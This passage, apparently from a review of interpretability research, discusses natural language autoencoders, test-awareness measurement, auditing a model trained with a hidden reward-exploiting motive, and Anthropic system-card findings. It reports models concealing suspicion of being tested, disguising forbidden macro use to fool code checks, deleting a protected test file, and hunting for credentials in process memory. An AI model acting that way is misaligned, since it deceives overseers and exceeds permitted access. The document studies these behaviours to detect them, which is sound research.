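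They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

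Here *h̄* is the average activation. An NLA that always rebuilt the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.18 and the score is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

The NLAs in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation. Because the formula uses squares, the typical error is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance from the average. The score depends on the size of the error, not on how much it affects the model's behaviour, so the missing part could be noise or could contain a fact an auditor needs. An NLA with a high score can also still produce descriptions that contain false sentences.

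### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue for Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian.

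The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then counted language names in the descriptions of five conversations, each of which had ended in a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found training data of this kind.

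This is the most convincing case in the paper because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that people could check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the data caused the behaviour. That is likely, but the paper doesn't report retraining the model without those examples, which would settle the question.

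In a second case from the audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported the finding that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

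### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with a secret it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

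To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and used a language model to check the descriptions for signs of test awareness. They flagged a transcript if the model found such signs in at least one description.

| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
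| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share | Under 1% |

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. One check was the comparison between tests and real use in the table. In another, they steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Steering towards it raised the flagged share and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The flagged share was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

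These checks support using the measure to compare tests, which is all the researchers claim for it. The percentages depend on the rule for flagging. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would flag about 40% of transcripts by chance. The low figures for real use suggest that the false alarm rate is far below 1%, at least on ordinary conversations. The awareness label is also broad. It included the description "consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem.

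The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens out of several thousand, and the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right beside the remarks. If the measure flags nothing, that doesn't establish that the model believed the scenario was real.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

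An NLA can also test whether the content of a description affects the output. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, Δ, gave them a direction for steering:

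*h′* = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme.

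A direction built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the service Anthropic's customers use.

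### Invented details

NLAs often describe details that are not in the text. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Most false claims are related to the subject, and claims about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes.

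With more training, the reconstructions improved but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. A statement like "the model is planning to mislead the grader" can't be checked this way, so the error rate for the statements that matter most in an audit is unknown.

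Activation oracles, a closely related tool, answer specific questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train them on examples where the answer is already known. Asking a question is convenient, but the oracle may guess the answer from the wording. In the Russian case, an oracle asked whether the user was Russian could have said yes because the question suggested it. Nobody would have known to ask that question, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. They also got good oracles from a simpler kind of preliminary training than an NLA, so an NLA isn't the most practical starting point.

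NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Probes and SAEs are much better suited to monitoring everything a model does.

### Finding a planted motive

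The most direct test of usefulness was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI models during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented study claimed that the scoring systems rated such recipes higher. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

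Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

An auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time on a model with a single planted motive behind dozens of odd habits. The NLA started as a copy of the model it was examining, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and some of its success may have come from this knowledge rather than from the activations. This doesn't matter much to an auditor, who only wants to find the motive, but it weakens the claim that the NLA was reading the motive from the activations. The finding is further limited because NLAs at a later layer did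 not mention the motive, and because auditors who could search the documents describing the biases did well without an NLA.

### The Mythos Preview assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how these tools fit into a full assessment. It includes the descriptions alongside SAE features, probes, steering and a much larger body of behavioural tests. Anthropic published the card in April, a month before the NLA paper, and calls the descriptions "activation verbalizer explanations" in it.

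Staff used the SAE features to monitor training. They chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, periodically sampled transcripts from training, and flagged any transcript in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

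In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. This was a valid solution, but rewarding it could teach a model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. An ordinary check of the result would not have revealed that concern.

In one task, Mythos Preview used macros after the user had forbidden them, and put an unused line reading "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the NLA descriptions at that line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify. NLA descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, while the SAE had features for rule-breaking but showed none for grading.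 Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be correct, but a second method is a weak check on the first if failing to confirm a finding never counts as evidence against it. According to the card, nobody tested whether these representations affected what the model did.

#### How much test awareness mattered

The card's summary reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This matches the detailed results, in which 71.3% of separate conversations had no unspoken awareness. Of the model's individual turns, 7.6% showed awareness of some kind and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real internal coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA's results, so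 the exact rate is uncertain.

For a release decision, it matters more whether the awareness made the model behave better. Anthropic tested this by steering an earlier version of the model, weakening directions associated with tests and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it stayed below the rate for unsteered Opus 4.6. If steering removed most of the awareness, this is evidence that the safety scores were somewhat too favourable but not meaningless.

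#### Investigating incidents

Anthropic also used these tools to examine incidents in which early versions of the model overstepped. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. It searched the computer for them, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for security risks was active from the first search, and an NLA description read "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory".

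When the researchers weakened the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model stopped looking for credentials and used ordinary methods. The model also searched less when they strengthened the feature, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and a reason to avoid it, so its activity during an incident doesn't show which way it influenced the model.

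### Whether any of this changed a decision

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the card doesn't attribute that decision to interpretability. Interpretability came closest to having a role in a deployment decision earlier, when the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent. The review included a behavioural audit in which steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Research leaders considered the combined results and approved internal use. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged later as employees used the model.

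Anthropic states that it "sometimes mitigated" problems that SAE monitoring had exposed, although it doesn't specify in the card which problems it fixed. This is the clearest documented effect of an interpretability method on how the company trained a model. Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the model based on the features themselves, which is sensible because a model trained to keep a deception feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it. The Russian replies may be a second case of interpretability affecting training, since developers normally remove bad training data once they find it, but the NLA paper reports only the discovery.

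Later cards continued this kind of analysis. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 cites the Mythos Preview card and uses the same monitoring of internal features. In June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model knew its reckless actions were transgressive. This repeats the main finding from Mythos Preview, so the problem persisted after Anthropic had identified it.

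By September, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to security incidents the company had disclosed, which involved the models' behavior outside the laboratory. No reading of the models' activations had changed the rating beforehand.

The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the model's internals in its card and a test of whether the model tries to keep training from changing its goals. Interpretability has therefore become a routine part of Anthropic's assessments, and on this reference's scale NLAs have reached internal use by the developer.

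### Outside access to internals

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, developed the NLAs and chose which cases to publish. Anthropic has released the method's code and NLAs for several open models, which makes the NLA a public tool as well. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot repeat the Claude audits without access to Claude's activations. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a similar pair of models.

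The misuse probes described earlier are a documented use of activations at Google, but they check requests to a model already in service. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its models and safeguards. On 16 November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that the four assessors may inspect internal models, source code and training data.

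Access of this kind does not have to involve interpretability. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can judge the quality of those tests without reading any activations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. It also reports that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should be able to tell what Apollo was unable to examine.

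Critics think these arrangements fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. His pledge followed a similar one by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

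Goodfire is the assessor most likely to look at activations, since interpretability is its business, but it also has the most complicated relationship with OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI evidently wanted better tools for explaining such incidents, though its interest doesn't show that Goodfire's tools explained these. Goodfire is therefore assessing a company that considered buying it, and is backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor. OpenAI's programme rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods are meant for problems like this.

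Outside investigators can do more when a developer publishes its training data as well as its model. Ai2, a research institute, publishes both, and in September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used its data and code to trace a language model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test ways to fix it. Anthropic used a similar search to confirm the explanation for Opus 4.6's Russian replies. Only Anthropic could run this search, because Claude's training data is private.

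## Why methods stop short of use

Most interpretability methods for deep networks never get further than a paper or a software library. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame academic incentives, others blame weak methods or lack of access to models, and some think it is too early to expect results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes an awkward time for the field, in which success stories are multiplying but researchers still expect responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

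### Judging research by the decisions it changes

The fullest diagnosis is in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (May 2026). It argues that the field needs evaluation criteria more than new methods. It calls work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that a person would not otherwise have made. The NLA's descriptions meet this definition if Anthropic removed the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies because of them, but a description that only confirms what a transcript already shows does not.

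Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action to take, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that ends by suggesting its findings "could inform safety research" is low on both. The Barclays monitor is fairly concrete, but nobody has shown that it prevents mistakes at a bank. Orgad and colleagues give two examples of work that is high on both: methods that correct a fact by editing a model's weights, and a study that found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters.

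The definition fits activation probes poorly. When a probe sends a request to a second classifier, software acts on the score and nobody has to learn anything about the model. Orgad and colleagues probably don't mean to exclude such cases, since their own examples include systems that use a model's internal signals to decide when to pass a question on. But if these cases count, a method can be actionable without helping anyone understand the network, and most deployed probes are actionable only in this sense.

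### Academic incentives

The first reason Orgad and colleagues give is that researchers have little incentive to make their work useful. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Interpretability also has no agreed test of success, whereas in most of machine learning a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark.

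They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure proves very little, because it depends on how many people review each paper. If three reviewers each flag 8% of papers independently, at least one of them will flag about 22%. The workshop's topic could also have biased the figure in either direction, since it probably attracted authors who cared about usefulness and reviewers who were looking for papers that weren't useful. And without a figure for other fields, nobody can say whether 21.8% is high.

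Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *From Insights to Actions*, which studies how much interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models. They collected every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers those cite and are cited by, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and sorted more than 550 influential papers by theme.

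Other researchers cite this work a good deal. A random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called the research important. Many also said it had influenced their own work:

| Reported influence | Respondents who work on interpretability | Other respondents |
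|---|---|---|
| Gave them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changed how they think about what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| Helped them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Orgad and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the influence was mostly conceptual, which is partly right. Authors cite the influential interpretability papers most often as background, and 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. But Mosbach and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion, because over a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. Mosbach is an author of both papers, so the difference is probably one of emphasis.

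That third likely overstates the practical influence of interpretability. It starts from the ten most successful papers, so it is weak evidence about a typical one. The study also counts datasets for measuring stereotypes as part of the subfield, although researchers can use them without looking inside a model. Some of the new methods for reducing bias built on those datasets. Only one of the 138 respondents was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey measures influence on research and provides almost no evidence about products.

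Survey respondents who worked on interpretability, or read more of it, rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than other respondents did. They may know its weaknesses better. Alternatively, Mosbach and colleagues suggest, outsiders may mostly read the best-known papers, while insiders also read the average ones.

Academic incentives may well explain why so few academic papers test an application, but they don't seem to be the main obstacle to use. Companies gain from methods that work, yet they have only partly succeeded in deploying them. Goodfire sells interpretability and has a documented deployment at Rakuten, but Guide Labs names no customers for Steerling-8B. Academic incentives also don't explain why Google DeepMind, a well-funded company with products to protect, would back the wrong method. Its researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which later performed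 worse than simple probes.

### Toy models, chosen examples and untested hypotheses

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues criticised interpretability researchers for relying on toy models, picking their best examples, and treating hypotheses about a network as conclusions. Researchers have since dealt with some of these problems.

Researchers now study large models as well as small ones, and have trained sparse autoencoders on commercial Claude models and on a model with a trillion parameters. The tasks they study have expanded less. Orgad and colleagues note that many mechanistic studies still examine how a model picks a single next token, while users ask for whole answers. An explanation of one token may not help someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file after 200 steps.

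Benchmarks make it harder for researchers to rely on examples they chose themselves, because they have to report results on cases someone else selected. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, covers two common kinds of mechanistic work, which are finding the circuit that performs a task and finding where the model represents an intermediate quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum. According to Orgad and colleagues, researchers previously had no way to compare methods for either. However, MIB compares interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". A high score therefore doesn't show that a method beats those that ignore the network's internals. AxBench did include such methods, and prompting performed best.

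Case studies are still open to criticism because Anthropic chose which of its audits to publish, and no benchmark covers investigations into why a particular model behaved strangely.

The most persistent habit is treating hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers now have good tests for causal claims, such as ablation and activation patching, but they do not always run them. The Barclays researchers called their monitor mechanistic without intervening on the agent. For some tasks in which Mythos Preview broke rules, Anthropic published readings of what the model represented without testing whether those representations affected its actions.

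Better tests moved sparse autoencoders further from use by showing that simpler methods did several of the same jobs better. Some methods may therefore never get past the prototype stage because a simpler one works.

### Access and expertise

The remaining barrier on Orgad and colleagues' list is that methods are hard to deploy. Many require specialist libraries and a good understanding of a model's internals, and most need access to its weights and activations. The models that worry safety researchers most are often proprietary, so outsiders cannot apply these methods to them.

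The history of Shapley values fits this explanation. The general version of SHAP, which became common in finance, only has to query a model, and that is often all a firm can do with a model it buys from a supplier. Probes also fit, because the ones known to run on proprietary models belong to the companies that own those models.

Access helps explain who can use an interpretability method, but a method may not be worth using even for people who can run it. Makers of AI devices for medical imaging have full access to their own networks, and free software can draw heatmaps for most of them. Yet in the products that McNamara and colleagues examined, the most common type of explanation was "none". The experiments with clinicians gave device makers little reason to add heatmaps. Google DeepMind also had the weights, the engineers and some of the field's best-known experts when it decided to put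 less effort into sparse autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons. Models had begun to recognise tests, resist being shut down and exploit flaws in how developers scored them, so researchers had more important behaviour to study. Ambitious interpretability work, including the team's own, had also made less progress than the team had hoped.

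Some of the obstacles were technical. Sparse autoencoders left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component of a network, others can take over part of its function, which makes the component look less important than it is. Agents that call tools and write long chains of reasoning are also much harder to trace than a model that produces one token.

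The team also blames how it measured progress. It had tried to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders while keeping few features active, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team thinks it learned far more from the tests in which these features lost to plain probes, because those tested a prediction that could fail.

Google DeepMind now wants each project to have a long-term goal related to preparing for artificial general intelligence, and a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on current models. For example, a project meant to make future models behave the same way whether or not they are being tested could try to suppress test awareness in a current one. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as prompts and probes. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to about two weeks. They then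 look for a task that would validate what they found, and move on if they can't find one.

The post's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The example supports trying simple methods first, but the 8% should be treated with caution because, as Google DeepMind points out, it is hard to verify that steering has removed test awareness and that the new behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention.

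The approach has at least coincided with real use. By January 2026, research by János Kramár and Josh Engels, two of the eight people who wrote the DeepMind post, had informed the deployment of probes in Gemini.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift towards work that can help with safety soon. Lindsey, who also led the steering of Sonnet 4.5, begins by describing the growing demand for such work.

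Part of that demand comes from models that reveal less in writing. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the important computation is not written down, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even if they are imperfect.

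Investigations are the other source of demand. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has to work out what caused such incidents and explain the causes to the public. This often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted, which its output may not show. The team still does basic research on how models reason and how training generalises.

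These decisions are stronger evidence than the workshop figure, because both teams had full access to leading models and had invested heavily in the ambitious programme, yet moved some of that investment elsewhere. The decisions are not independent, though, since DeepMind's main example is work by Lindsey's team. They show that two groups of experts expect to achieve more in the next few years by other means, not that complete understanding is impossible.

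### The case for ambitious interpretability

Days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author on the study of weight-sparse transformers, published a personal defence of the ambitious programme. Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run reveals a little, and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and lets the programmer discover several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing a model's state this directly would matter most if the model might be scheming, because an honest model and a deceptive one can behave identically in tests.

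Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when the model changes, while researchers who understand why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. The sparse models provide some evidence for this, since researchers correctly predicted a mistake from a circuit. But understanding a method's weakness doesn't always require a circuit. Simple arithmetic explains why averaging probes missed attacks in long prompts.

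Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model chooses the right name to complete a simple sentence, using a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained more than 1,500. Sparse models can perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a slightly stricter test. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse, not from existing ones.

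Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao thinks few people want to explain behaviours under stricter tests because the results look no more impressive than older ones. Gao therefore wants the field to give more credit for rigour, while Orgad and colleagues want more for applications. A conference could do both, but rewarding applications alone would not address the problem Gao describes. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues gives Gao some support. When asked what was missing from interpretability research, respondents most often named a unified understanding (25%), followed by practical use.

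The most serious objection, made in a reply to Gao's post, is that a large model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. Even if a person only needs to be able to investigate one question at a time, as Gao could answer, being certain of the answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that might change it. That again requires understanding the whole model. If the goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods can give, the difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one is no longer clear. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it because the benefits would be large if it succeeded.

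### Whether near-term use is a fair test

A broader defence covers all basic research. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that nobody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. In the commenter's example, Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible, and might have chosen another subject if every project had to be useful within ten years. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar argument by the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical insights. They largely agree with him, but want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, without requiring every project to be useful immediately.

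A method may become useful long after it is invented. Researchers had linear probes in 2016, when no product clearly needed them, and companies reported using them to guard Gemini and Claude about ten years later. Shapley's formula dates from 1953, and it took even longer to be used for explaining credit models.

These examples are biased because people remember the ideas that succeeded. Capsule networks also looked promising at first. Linear probes were quick to build and test, so their history is better evidence for trying many simple ideas than for working for years on a difficult one. Some basic findings have also proved useful much sooner. Orgad and colleagues credit research on induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it) with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The main papers on induction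 heads date from 2021 and 2022, and the Mamba paper they cite is from 2024.

Judging research by near-term results could also change what researchers choose to study. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that if interpretability methods have to outperform methods that ignore a model's internals, the ones that survive will be those that do, even if they explain nothing. The success of probes makes this worry reasonable, but it applies mainly to tasks such as detection and steering. Google DeepMind allows proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a motive that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving users.

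The strength of the argument for patience depends partly on how much time there is. Google DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value results within two to five years because they think AGI could arrive that soon. A discovery that becomes useful in 2045 would help them little, however important it is. But AI could also shorten the wait by doing much of the research, which would make the ambitious programme more attractive.

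Recent work on neurons shows how quickly researchers can now move from a basic question to a practical test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), like Cammarata, think single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tried using neurons for safety work, choosing them partly with the help of a Claude agent. The neurons needed no extra training or labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had altered. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already has such examples would still do better with an ordinary classifier, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for might start with the neurons.
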